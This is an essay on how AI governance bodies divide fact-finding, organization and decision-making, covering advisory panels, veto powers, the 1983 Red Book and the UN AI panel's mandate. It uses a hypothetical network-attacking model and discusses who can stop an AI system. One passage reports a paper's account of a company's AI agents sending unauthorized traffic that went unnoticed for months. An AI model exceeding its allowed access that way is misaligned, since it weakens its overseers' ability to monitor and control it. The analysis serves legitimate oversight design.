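# Separating technical, organizational and policy functions in AI governance bodies, and the cost in speed

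## What the technical, organizational and policy functions each decide

Governments, international organizations and AI companies have set up many bodies to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, including scientific panels, regulators, safety committees and company boards. Most of these bodies do only part of the work. A scientific panel may report that a model is dangerous but have no power to keep it off the market, while a board with that power may have nobody who can test the model. Designers often intend this split, giving fact-finding to experts who can only advise and binding decisions to a council, a board or an executive.

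Such a decision involves technical, organizational and policy work. Technical work means finding out what an AI system can do, how likely a harm is and how well a safeguard works. Organizational work means setting agendas, holding data, staffing reviews and carrying out decisions. Policy work means deciding which risks are acceptable and what others must do about them. One person could do all three, but would be answering different questions in each.

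### A model that may be able to attack networks

Suppose a company is about to release a new model. Its testers give the model one instruction, to break into a copy of a well-defended corporate network. It succeeds in three of twenty runs, with no human help.

The testers first have to find out whether the result is sound. Somebody may have left a password in the test files, or the copy may have been easier to attack than the original. The sample is also small. With three successes in twenty attempts, the true success rate could lie anywhere from about 3% to about 38% (95% confidence interval). The test may also understate the danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which sets out how the company means to comply with Californian and EU rules on severe AI risks, treats the result of a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better tools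 and techniques may get more out of the same model later.

The same document has three tiers of cyber capability. A Tier 2 model can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. A Tier 3 model can, among other things, devise and execute novel attack strategies against "hardened" ones when given only a goal. Where the model in the example belongs depends on how good the defenses were and whether its way in was new, and people who know network security have to judge that. They also have to estimate how much harm the capability would lead to, which depends on how many people would try this, how many attempts the company's filters would catch, and how fast defenders would patch the holes. These are all questions of fact, even if nobody knows the answers yet.

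Someone also has to decide whether a test result goes to the head of safety that night or into the next week's report, and whether the test is rerun by the same testers or by people with no stake in it. If early customers already have the model, someone needs the authority to switch off their access and has to be reachable even on a Sunday. OpenAI describes a plan in which reports of a possible incident may come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff judge how severe the incident is and notify the right internal teams, response teams contain the problem, and the company works out whether the law requires it to tell the authorities and by when.

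A governance body can fail on its organizational function alone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a working paper on who has the authority to stop an AI system, recounts that OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorized traffic from the company's own AI agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The paper distinguishes technical control, meaning that someone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, meaning that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Building an off switch that works, for example, is a technical matter, and making sure that a named engineer can reach it is an organizational one. Ordering its use is a policy decision, unless somebody has given the engineer standing permission in advance.

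Suppose the rerun confirms the result, and the testers estimate that, with the safeguards on, the chance of a billion-dollar attack within a year is 1 in 200. No further test will show whether that risk is acceptable. Waiting three months would cost the company revenue and delay the banks and hospitals that wanted to use the model to find holes in their own systems. Releasing now would put people who never bought anything at risk. Somebody has to choose which of these groups bears the harm. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) finds that technical policymaking reaches its limits where a problem is ambiguous or contested. Laws contain many choices of this kind. For example, *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) cites the EU AI Act's outright ban on social scoring by governments, which no measurement could have produced by itself.

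People disagree about who may make these choices. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) says developers and operators should not set acceptable risk levels alone. In practice, companies decide much of this themselves. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the company has treated models as over a capability threshold when its testers could not rule that out. Both are policy decisions, even if they appear in a technical document, because the first sets how much harm is too much and the second determines what to assume when testing is inconclusive.

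That overlap has led to an objection to the whole division. *A Nested Model for AI Design and Validation* (2024) argues that nobody can handle the technical layer without considering the regulatory requirements. Regulators commonly demand transparency, and engineers who read the rules only after building a system may find that they have not provided it. The objection is partly right. The testers in the example needed to know what counts as a serious attack before they could design the test, so policy comes in at the start as well as at the end. But what counts as serious and whether the model did it are still separate questions, and a body that confuses them can present a preference as a finding.

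### Advising, recommending, vetoing and deciding

Knowing what kind of question a body handles says little about what happens when it answers. Its authority comes in four degrees.

An advisory body only supplies findings, perhaps with options. In the example, it would report the 15% success rate and the wide margin of error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has such a panel. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated its members, who gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy.

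A recommending body proposes a course of action, such as holding the release until the filters catch nearly all attack requests. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal team of safety leaders, makes recommendations that range from approving a deployment to asking for more tests or stronger protections, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A recommending body is still advisory because the leadership may lawfully refuse. But refusing a specific proposal is more awkward than ignoring a finding, especially under a duty to respond, which requires a decision-maker who rejects advice to say so and give reasons.

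A veto is only a power to block, so its holder can keep a model off the market but cannot order the company to fix it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where each station answers in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket.

Vetoes can also work against caution. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a technical body could act quickly on limits to AI research, development and deployment, but any single member of the treaty's Executive Council could veto its actions. A designer therefore has to consider what a veto applies to. A veto over releases guards against misses (failing to stop a real danger), while one over restrictions guards against false alarms (stopping something harmless) and makes misses more likely.

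Deciding means issuing a binding order. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every company to name who can halt a system: "Not recommend stopping. Not request a delay. Not publish concerns. Stop it." Some powers described as recommendations also meet this definition. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for governing a single project to build artificial general intelligence, calls for technical experts to have full board membership and make "binding recommendations", which are decisions because they bind.

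None of this settles who actually gets their way. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Their model has a superior who holds the right to decide and a subordinate who proposes projects. Each may or may not discover which project is best. Call the superior's chance of finding out *E* and the subordinate's *e*. A superior who knows picks what she prefers. A superior who does not know does best to approve the proposal, provided the two want roughly similar things, because choosing blind could end worse. The subordinate's proposal therefore settles the matter with probability

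(1 − *E*) × *e*.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the superior is a company's leadership and the subordinate is its safety team. If the leadership can work out one case in ten for itself and the team can work out eight in ten, the team's proposal settles 72% of cases, even though the team has no formal power. If the leadership can work out six in ten, the figure falls to 32%. When a board cannot interpret a cyber evaluation, its advisory panel may in effect be making the decisions.

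When the board and a subordinate want different things, the subordinate has a reason to withhold information, since the board overrules more often when it knows more.

Aghion and Tirole's theory is about firms, and they offer no data on anything like an AI safety panel. They also admit that real authority is hard to measure. Anyone judging such a panel could use one of the methods they suggest, which is to count how often the decision-maker overrules the advisers, then correct for proposals the advisers never made because they expected them to be rejected.

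### Where other authors draw the lines

Other literature uses the same words with different meanings. *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (Gasser and Almeida, 2017) puts three layers between society and AI applications. The idea of layers comes partly from the design of computer networks, where engineers split a complex system into levels so that they have fewer interdependencies to analyze at once. The technical layer at the bottom consists of algorithms and data, with principles such as accuracy, auditability and fairness. The ethical layer above it holds criteria for judging what algorithms do, many of them drawn from human rights. An insurance program that charges people more because of their gender or age would fail these criteria. The social and legal layer on top covers creating institutions and allocating responsibility for regulation.

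Gasser and Almeida mainly sorted governance instruments. They thought standards and principles for algorithms could come in the near term and national legislation later. Their scheme has no organizational layer, and the question of whether a 1-in-200 risk is acceptable would fall somewhere in the upper two layers.

In *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) present the hourglass model, which they developed with companies and tested with a large Finnish financial firm. The top layer is the environment, which includes laws, voluntary principles and pressure from stakeholders. The bottom layer is the AI system, where developers handle tasks such as data management, testing and documentation. Between them is the organizational layer, where managers turn requirements from above into working practice. The model also places a firm's tolerance for risk in this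 layer. That makes sense in a guide for a single firm, since the law is set outside it, but risk tolerance is a policy question, so the label "organizational" can mislead readers.

Mäntymäki and colleagues also list one scheme that runs from team to organization to industry, and another that follows the strategic, tactical and operational levels of management. The five-layer framework of 2025 starts with laws and ends with certification. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) come closest to the usage here in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, where they list "technical, organizational, policy" as levels of intervention. They credit the five-layer scheme containing these levels to Gasser and Almeida, but Gasser and Almeida's 2017 article has three layers.

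From here on, "technical", "organizational" and "policy" refer to functions, meaning kinds of question. A question keeps its label whoever decides it, so a chief executive who accepts a risk is doing policy work, just as a parliament would be. One body may perform several functions, and the table classifies each body by its main one. The OpenAI rows on advice and decisions are based on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks.

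| Main function | Body | What it does | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Expert Advisory Panel, International AI Safety Report | Gives the chair technical feedback | Advises |
| Technical | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Publishes assessments of AI risks | Advises |
| Technical | EU Scientific Panel | Sends the Commission's AI Office formal warnings ("qualified alerts") | Advises |
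| Technical | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Reviews safeguards against severe risks | Recommends |
| Organizational | OpenAI's incident response teams | Investigate and contain incidents | Act within the company's response plan |
| Policy | OpenAI's leadership | Approves or rejects the group's recommendations | Decides |
| Policy | Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board | Reviews the leadership's decisions | Oversees |
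| Policy | European Parliament and Council of the EU | Adopted the AI Act | Decide |

### What the split does to speed

Splitting the work takes time because each function has to hand its part to the next. In the example, the rerun might take a day and the memo another, and the leadership might meet on Thursday. If early customers have the model, any who want to attack a network have had it all week. Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition, people have control only if they can step in while that can still change the outcome.

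Aghion and Tirole modeled how urgency affects a superior's checks on a subordinate's proposals. The superior can start checking only when a proposal arrives, and each day of checking delays the decision and reduces her profit. The less time she has, the less she checks, and if she expects the subordinate's aims to be close enough to her own, she approves without checking. Their example was a product launch, where delay loses profit rather than letting damage spread, but the reasoning requires only that delay be harmful. A divided body in a hurry may therefore keep its checks and act late, or act on time because the people with the right to decide have approved the technical staff's proposals with little or no checking.

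The draft treaty instead lets the technical body act first and the council overrule it afterwards. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement contingent delegation. Because reversing something already under way is disruptive, the superior steps in only when she would otherwise lose a lot, and smaller mistakes go uncorrected. Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how fast the damage grows while people deliberate, and on how much is lost by stopping a model that turns out to be harmless.

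## Whether to separate fact-finding from decision-making

Separating fact-finding from decision-making adds days, so it has to bring some benefit. Much of the evidence about that benefit comes from a dispute involving US regulators of toxic chemicals. By the early 1980s, critics were attacking federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. An industry group and a bill in Congress both proposed moving the scientific work from the agencies to outside panels, and Congress asked for a study of the idea.

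### What the 1983 report recommended

The study was published in 1983 as the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which regulators call the Red Book. The Council is the operating arm of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Its committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment uses the available facts to describe how a hazard affects people's health. Risk management weighs the possible responses and picks one, considering costs, engineering and politics as well as the assessment. These are close to the technical and policy functions in the previous section.

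The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. Assessors ask whether a chemical causes a particular harm, how the chance of harm rises with the dose, and how much of the chemical people take in. Then they describe the overall risk and how uncertain it is. In the earlier example of a model that may be able to attack networks, testers would ask whether it can break in, how its success depends on its tools and number of attempts, how many attackers would have access to it, and how likely a serious attack would then be.

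The committee wanted agencies to write up each assessment, including why they had chosen one method of inference over another, and to send major assessments to independent scientists for review. It also wanted all agencies to share the same guidelines, and a standing board to keep them up to date. It rejected moving risk assessment into a separate organization. Some later readers concluded that assessors should work separately from decision-makers, which goes much further than the committee's recommendations.

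The committee had compared several arrangements. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a research office prepared assessments for some regulatory offices, while others did their own. At the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, a single directorate had assessed risks and drafted the early options for controlling them since 1976. No arrangement produced clearly better assessments. Where assessors worked in a separate organization from the regulators, the committee saw delays and found the two groups pursuing different agendas. It thought the basic problem was a shortage of scientific knowledge, which no reorganization would fix.

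This is weak evidence about structure. The committee admitted that it had little data and no accepted criteria for comparing agencies, and it relied heavily on its members' own experience. It also studied government agencies, which do not sell the chemicals they assess, so it did not examine the pressure on an AI safety team that tests a model its own company sells.

### Four arguments for separation

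Experts may know better than anyone how likely a harm is, but that gives them no mandate to choose how much of it other people must bear. For example, the Consumer Product Safety Commission convened a panel of scientists to evaluate the evidence that formaldehyde causes cancer. The National Research Council's committee thought the panel had worked well, and scientists accepted the panel's assessment, but federal agencies still regulated formaldehyde differently. The committee did not object, since agencies can have good reasons to respond differently to the same risk. If so, someone with the authority to choose a response had to do so even after scientists had accepted the assessment.

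This argument is about who makes the final choice, and it does not show that the experts need their own institution, because advisers inside an agency can leave the choice to its head. It also assumes that the decision-maker has a mandate. An elected government does, but the people whom a cyberattack would hurt never chose the chief executive of an AI company. Moving the decision from the safety team to the chief executive gives the public no more say.

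One argument for separation is that people more readily believe a finding when those who produced it gain nothing from the resulting decision. The 1983 committee found that independent scientific review made assessments better and harder to challenge later. The EPA, for example, produced its own pesticide assessments but had to send proposals to cancel or restrict pesticides to a Scientific Advisory Panel. Its final assessments were generally of high quality, and both the public and the regulated companies accepted them. An organization can therefore get much of the credibility from outside reviewers without moving its fact-finders to a separate body, as long as the reviewers can see the evidence. For an AI model, reviewers would need access to the model and the test records, not just a summary.

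Separation should also help the public hold decision-makers to account. A minister can avoid blame for her decision by claiming that the science left her no choice, but that is harder if the scientists have published only findings. Opponents of separate institutions argued, however, that the public cannot hold an agency to account for the result unless the agency is responsible for the assessment as well as the decision. A regulator that relies on an outside assessor can always blame the assessment.

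Which side is right depends largely on how much the decision-maker understands. A board that approves its advisers' proposals because it cannot judge them, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, can truthfully say it followed the experts. The critics of 1983 pointed out that an agency would still need its own scientists to interpret someone else's assessment. So the accountability argument works only if the deciding body also pays for technical staff, which duplicates some of the work.

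The fourth argument is that assessors who must please a government or investors may shade their findings. It supports separate institutions more than the other three do, because a distinction on paper does not protect an assessor whose manager can dismiss her. The 1983 committee accepted that organizational separation may help here. But the members of a new body must also be independent. When Congress created expert panels on consumer products in 1981, it barred government employees and anyone with financial ties to a manufacturer or seller. People who meet a similar standard may be hard to find in AI, where industry funds much of the research. Tony Oweke notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the forty experts on the UN's new scientific panel work mainly for big US technology companies.

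Independent experts can shade their findings too, for instance by leaving out whatever might reassure a board that they want to stop a model.

Evidence can also get lost even when nobody means to mislead. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) notes that scientific journals have traditionally judged in one decision whether a finding is sound and whether it deserves attention, so replications and negative results have often been hard to publish. He suggests testing institutions for AI research agents that judge soundness separately. A safety team that wrote up only the results likely to change a release decision would lose evidence in the same way as the journals.

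### Experts who answer questions nobody asked

Separating assessors from decision-makers can lead the assessors to study the wrong thing. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008, final version 2009) addressed this problem at the EPA. According to the National Academies' summary of the report, major assessments of some chemicals were taking more than ten years. The EPA had been working on trichloroethylene, a chemical linked to cancer, since the 1980s and did not expect to finish before 2010. Separation was only one possible cause of the delays. The agency was also short of money and trained staff, and scientists argued for years about whether the data on a chemical justified departing from standard assumptions.

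But the National Research Council's new committee also blamed the belief, based on a misreading of the 1983 report, that assessors should not concern themselves with the decisions their work was meant to inform. Assessors who do not know what the decision is cannot tell when they have done enough. They may, for instance, spend months on a detailed analysis of uncertainty that would not change anyone's choice.

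Traditionally, an agency that saw a sign of danger first asked how likely and how serious the harm was. The committee's main change was to have the agency first ask what it could do about the danger, and then how each option would change the risk. Earlier reports had also called for more attention to options, but the committee said none had put them first.

*Toward Improved Risk-Based Decision-Making*, the last chapter of the National Academies' report, divides the process into three phases. In the first, managers, assessors and people with a stake in the outcome define the problem and list the options. In the second, assessors plan and carry out the assessment, and someone checks whether it is good enough to tell the options apart. If it is not, the work goes back to planning. In the third, managers consider the assessment alongside costs and other concerns, then decide. Outsiders take part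 throughout, but time limits prevent them from delaying a decision indefinitely.

Suppose the testers in the cyber example are told only to assess the model. They report a 1-in-200 chance of a billion-dollar attack within a year (the numbers here are invented). The leadership then asks about releasing the model only to banks and hospitals with verified identities, and the testers have to start again. If the two groups had met first, the testers would have assessed both kinds of release. They might have reported 1 in 200 for a general release and 1 in 2,000 for the restricted one, and the leadership could have compared them the same day.

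The committee kept part of the separation between fact-finding and decision-making. Managers help choose the questions, but their preferences must not influence the answers. It was unknown whether an agency could follow this rule in practice, so the committee recommended demonstration projects to find out.

A manager can also steer the result just by choosing the questions. The committee warned against restricting the list of options unnecessarily and said it should usually include doing nothing. At an AI company, the list should also include not releasing the model at all, because an executive who leaves that option out has partly decided the outcome before testing begins.

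### Value judgments inside the findings

Answering even the right question involves value judgments, because someone has to choose what to measure and how much evidence is enough, and those choices affect who gets hurt. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of how governments use science, argues that regulators cannot cleanly separate science from policy.

Suppose a company counts a model as dangerous if it can break into the cyber test's network more than 5% of the time. The earlier result of three successes in twenty runs fits any true rate from about 3% to about 38%. With that same result, the model passes if the testers must prove it is dangerous, because the rate could be 3%, but fails if they must prove it is safe, because the rate could be 38%. Demanding proof of danger leads to more misses, and demanding proof of safety leads to more false alarms, so whoever sets the standard of proof is making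 a policy choice.

Chemical assessors face many choices like this. They often have to estimate effects on people at low doses from data on animals at high doses, and they must choose a mathematical model to do so. The National Research Council's 1983 committee conceded that these are policy choices. It wrote that moving assessors elsewhere would move the choices with them, into an organization that "would then have to become politically accountable".

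The committee proposed settling such choices in advance. A guideline might name the model that assessors must use unless they have good scientific evidence for another. The policy choice is then visible, applies to every chemical, and is made before anyone knows which company it will hurt. An AI regulator could likewise decide once, for all AI models, whether testers must prove that a model is dangerous or that it is safe.

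This is the best reply to the objection, but it is incomplete. The 2009 report found assumptions in EPA practice that appeared in no guideline. For example, assessors often left out chemicals that nobody had studied enough, so those chemicals carried no weight in the decision, as if they were harmless. An AI evaluation can fail in the same way when nobody has built a test for some danger and the final report does not mention the danger.

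*UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) also criticizes the choice of what to study. The UN panel has a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" and promises a balanced analysis of risks and opportunities. McNeil objects that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is already political. The panel's preliminary report presents evidence that a few firms in a few countries control the computing power, data and talent behind AI. In his reading, the panel nevertheless treats other countries' exclusion from the AI economy as the problem and favors spreading AI quickly. He argues that this would make those countries more dependent on the same firms.

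McNeil is right that the panel did not choose its starting point on the basis of evidence. A panel that first asked whether countries should adopt AI this fast would have looked for different evidence. But he also criticizes the panel for proposing a Global AI Fund, which is a recommendation rather than a finding. Although stricter separation would have kept the fund out of the report, it could not have settled which subjects the panel should study. The remedy for that is to let more people take part in choosing the subjects. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* argued in 1996 that analysis and citizen involvement must be combined rather than done one after the other.

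### Advice that nobody has to follow

A panel that can only advise may do excellent work and still have no effect. The National Research Council's 1983 committee found some ways this happens. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration's Bureau of Foods could bypass the temporary panels that reviewed the bureau's assessments. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health had no procedure to ensure that anyone properly considered its reviewers' comments.

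The 1981 law on consumer products closed both gaps. Before the Consumer Product Safety Commission could write a rule on a product that it suspected of causing cancer, birth defects or genetic mutations, it had to consult a panel of seven scientists. The panel had 120 days to report unless the Commission gave it longer. The Commission had to consider the report and include the panel's evaluation in any advance notice that it planned to propose a rule and in any final rule. Apparently, it could still disagree with the panel.

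Requiring consultation and a public record is about as far as a designer can go without turning advice into a decision. If the panel's estimate had bound the Commission, seven unelected scientists would have made part of the rule. The requirement keeps an official from quietly ignoring advice, though she can still reject it. The protection is weaker inside a company, where the leadership may reject its safety group's recommendation without anyone outside learning of it.

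Governments can also ignore a panel because they had no part in its work. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke, a former AI negotiator at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a conflict between scientific credibility and political legitimacy. Scientists lose credibility if governments interfere too much, but findings produced in complete isolation may be useless to policymakers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to have both. Experts assess the evidence and write the reports, while governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. A government that has approved a summary will find it harder to dismiss later.

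This takes a long time. An IPCC cycle lasts six to seven years, and a similar body for biodiversity takes about three. Oweke adds that approving IPCC reports has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. A six-year-old assessment of AI would mostly describe systems that nobody uses any more. The UN's AI panel, which reports every year, is more independent of governments, though developing countries had wanted some link to it. This may make the panel faster and more credible, but governments will have less reason to treat its findings as their own.

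### Sorting the judgments

A designer can sort judgments by imagining two equally competent experts who see the same evidence, one much more cautious about risk than the other. If they would reach the same answer, the technical body can handle the judgment alone. Otherwise, the judgment involves a value, and the policy body should settle it beforehand as a general rule where it can. Where it can't, the two bodies have to work on the judgment together, or the policy body has to decide once the facts are established. Applying this test to the cyber example gives the following result.

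| Judgment | Would a more cautious expert answer differently? | Who should make it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether somebody left a password in the test files | No | Technical body |
| How often the model broke in, and the margin of error under an agreed method | No | Technical body |
| Whether testers must prove danger or prove safety | Yes, but one rule can cover all models | Policy body writes the rule and technical body applies it |
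| Which harms to test for | Yes | Both together |
| Which release options to compare | Yes | Both together |
| Whether an unexpected result calls for new options | Yes | Both together |
| Whether a 1-in-200 risk is acceptable | Yes | Policy body, after questioning the testers |

The estimate of 1 in 200 is harder to classify as fact-finding or decision-making. In principle it is a fact, but it depends on guesses about attackers and defenders, and a cautious expert will tend to guess higher. The testers should therefore give a range and say which guesses affect it most. The decision-makers can then ask what happens under the more pessimistic guesses.

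Working together also gives the more powerful body a chance to pressure the other. One safeguard is to limit when the two meet. They can agree on which harms and options to consider before testing, stay apart while the testers work, and meet again once the testers have written up their findings. Anyone who later suspects pressure can compare the written findings with what the decision-makers announced.

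The two bodies can do much of their joint work before an emergency. If they have already agreed which harms matter, what the options are and who has to prove what, only the measurement and the final choice remain when a danger appears. They won't have agreed on these things for a danger nobody foresaw, so the testers may have to bring in the decision-makers before they know what to measure.

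## Writing an advisory mandate: how a technical body informs without deciding

The experts' mandate sets out their task, their membership and what happens to their reports, and it should record much of what they and the decision-makers have to agree in advance. Its drafter has to settle who sets the questions, who appoints the experts, and whether they give findings, options or recommendations. The mandate should also cover how the experts report doubt and disagreement, who may change their text, whether they may publish without being asked, and whether anyone has to respond to them.

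The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, sets the mandate of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. This mandate is very different from that of the IPCC, where governments approve the summary. The UN panel's 40 experts report annually and can also issue short thematic briefs between reports. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where the experts present their report to governments, companies and other groups. The panel published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

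Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested something between the two while governments were still negotiating the resolution. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written for the research group Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, they proposed that 15 to 20 experts draft the annual report and a council of 40 governments approve it.

| | IPCC | UN Panel | Oxford proposal |
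|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Governments help define them | The Panel chooses, but military AI is off limits | Four fixed subjects, with topics chosen by experts |
| Appointments | Governments appoint the leadership | General Assembly appoints all 40 from the Secretary-General's list | Council approves 15 to 20 from a list by UN staff |
| Changes to the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | Only the Panel can make them | Two thirds of the council can make them |
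| Timing | Every six to seven years | Every year, plus briefs | Every year, plus six-monthly and ad hoc reports |

### Who sets the questions

A government is more likely to have a use for the answer to a question it asked, but governments that choose the questions can also leave out awkward subjects. In resolution 79/325 they limited the UN panel to non-military AI, so its preliminary report left out autonomous weapons and any military risks from chemical and biological misuse. A model that helps someone make a pathogen may help a soldier as much as a terrorist, so the panel can cover only part of the subject.

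Within that limit the Panel chooses its own subjects, and its choices have drawn criticism. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, ask why the Panel gives more space to the most advanced models and catastrophic risks than to the harms of existing systems. They point out that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. McNeil complained that the Panel took the rapid spread of AI for granted. These critics may be wrong about what the Panel should emphasize, but it could have answered them by publishing its reasons for choosing and ranking its subjects.

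A sensible clause would let decision-makers submit questions that the experts have to answer, and let the experts add their own. If decision-makers control the questions too tightly, a danger that specialists discuss openly will be missing from the reports, but if they have no say, they will struggle to connect the reports to any decision.

### Who appoints the experts

Governments will probably accept experts more readily if they helped choose them, but they may choose people who will tell them what they want to hear. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organization, one draft of the UN resolution included an independent committee to help oversee the selection, and the next gave states more control. Under the final text, the Secretary-General holds an open call and proposes 40 names, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality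 or an employer, and UN staff may not serve.

The nationality limit keeps any one country from dominating the Panel. It also means the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, have two members each. The Panel may therefore have too few people with first-hand knowledge of the newest systems, although nationality is a poor guide to where a scientist works.

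Involving every government did not satisfy all of them. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, quotes a US representative who objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members from more than 2,600 candidates. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. That objection is weak, because the Panel has no authority over anyone. The objection to the selection is harder to deal with, because a government that distrusts how members were chosen can dismiss any finding without discussing the evidence.

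One remedy is to let outsiders check the members' interests. UN candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must continue to disclose them, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the preliminary report. They compare this with the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and with the IPCC, where a standing committee reviews declarations in confidence. The database is the better model for AI because a skeptical government can check a member's declaration itself.

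Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would also shut out people in the industry, who know the most about new capabilities and risks. Morse and colleagues would therefore allow up to three people with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20. They would still bar people currently employed by industry or government, and consultants who earn significant sums from either, from the main expert committee, which writes the annual report.

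### Findings, options or recommendations

Under resolution 79/325, the UN panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can therefore include findings, such as the model's success rate in the network-attack example, and options, such as a restricted release with its estimated risk, but not a recommendation to choose the restricted release.

Experts can move from technical findings to policy judgments without noticing. The Panel wrote that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use unless someone has adapted and tested them for the local language and culture. Whether a system is "ready" depends on how many errors people will accept, which is a policy question. The Panel also called regular forums for AI developers, governments and scientists critical, and described a UN-based platform as "one promising option". That description is close to a recommendation, and it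 favors the UN, which created the Panel.

Such sentences would be safer as conditionals. "If governments want a forum open to every country, the UN already has the membership for it" gives readers the same information and leaves the choice to them.

Recommendations have an advantage over findings because their effects are easier to trace: people can check whether anyone followed them. An earlier UN advisory body on AI recommended creating a scientific panel, and the General Assembly then created one. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres contrasted the new panel with the earlier body, whose work he called policy-oriented.

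A body that advises on dangerous models usually does best to present options with their estimated consequences. If it reports only a finding, an official can reply that she does not know what to do with it. If it recommends an action, she can argue about whether experts should be telling her what to do, and may never get to the evidence. If it gives her a set of options, she has to pick one or explain what is missing from the list.

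### Confidence and disagreement

The UN panel's preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Fudan University researchers regard rapid agreement among experts from so many countries as the report's main achievement. Tucker and colleagues think the panel smoothed over its disagreements, although its task includes documenting them. Both could be right. A reader can't tell whether forty people agreed on a sentence because the evidence was strong or because the sentence was vague.

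Suppose 30 of 40 experts put the yearly risk of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the other ten put it at 1 in 20. The median is 1 in 1,000, and the average is about 1 in 75, an estimate none of them gave. A statement that the experts broadly agree the risk is low would be true of three quarters of them, but a government might act very differently if it knew that the other ten put the risk fifty times higher.

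The Panel listed subjects on which it could not draw confident conclusions, including whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for the whole economy, and how far AI raises the risk that private actors will cause a pandemic. The list helps, but a lack of data and a dispute among experts call for different responses. More research may fill gaps in the data, but when experts disagree, decision-makers need to hear from both sides and find out what they disagree about.

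A mandate can require the experts to state, for each main finding, a range, the most important evidence, and how many members disagree and why. It should also define words such as "likely", so that one author doesn't use "likely" to mean 55% and another to mean 90%.

Morse and colleagues suggest that experts include every credible position in their reports, and that any government on the council be allowed to add a footnote of dissent. A footnote puts the government's disagreement on record without delaying the report. But a minister may object to a sentence because it is embarrassing, so the report should keep governments' footnotes separate from scientists' dissents.

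Members who publish their objections elsewhere, or resign to make them, probably had no proper way to record them in the report. A mandate can also encourage so much dissent that readers finish a heavily footnoted chapter without knowing what the experts agree on.

### Who may change the text

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, favored an IPCC-style process on AI because deep involvement by member states can help scientific conclusions gain political legitimacy. It acknowledged that including more people slows the work.

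The IPCC's summary needs consensus, so a single government can hold up a sentence. This makes delay likely even when almost everybody is satisfied. Suppose 40 governments each have a 2% chance of objecting to a given sentence, independently of one another. The chance that at least one objects is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%.

Governments would have to negotiate more than half the sentences. In practice, allies coordinate their objections rather than object independently, but the figure shows why line-by-line approval is slow.

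Under the Oxford proposal, the council can change the experts' wording only by a two-thirds vote. Of the 40 states, 27 have to agree, so any 14 can keep the original wording by refusing.

What happens when a vote fails matters more than the voting threshold. In the IPCC, a sentence that governments can't agree on stays out of the approved summary. In the Oxford proposal, the experts' text stands by default. The table shows how four possible rules would work in a council of 40 states if all of them voted.

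| Rule for each sentence | States needed to keep the experts' wording | States needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must approve it | 40 | 1 |
| Two thirds must approve it | 27 | 14 |
| Two thirds must agree to change it | 14 | 27 |
| Everyone must agree to change it | 1 | 40 |

Requiring consensus among governments protects the experts only if the rule applies to changing the text, because requiring consensus to approve the text gives every government a veto.

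The Oxford rule also has a weak point. If the council could not reach consensus on the finished report, Morse and colleagues would require a two-thirds vote to approve it. The same 14 states that can protect a sentence could therefore block the entire report, and they might threaten to do so unless the experts removed a sentence they disliked. A drafter who borrows the rule should add that the experts will publish the report under their own names if the council has not approved it by a set date.

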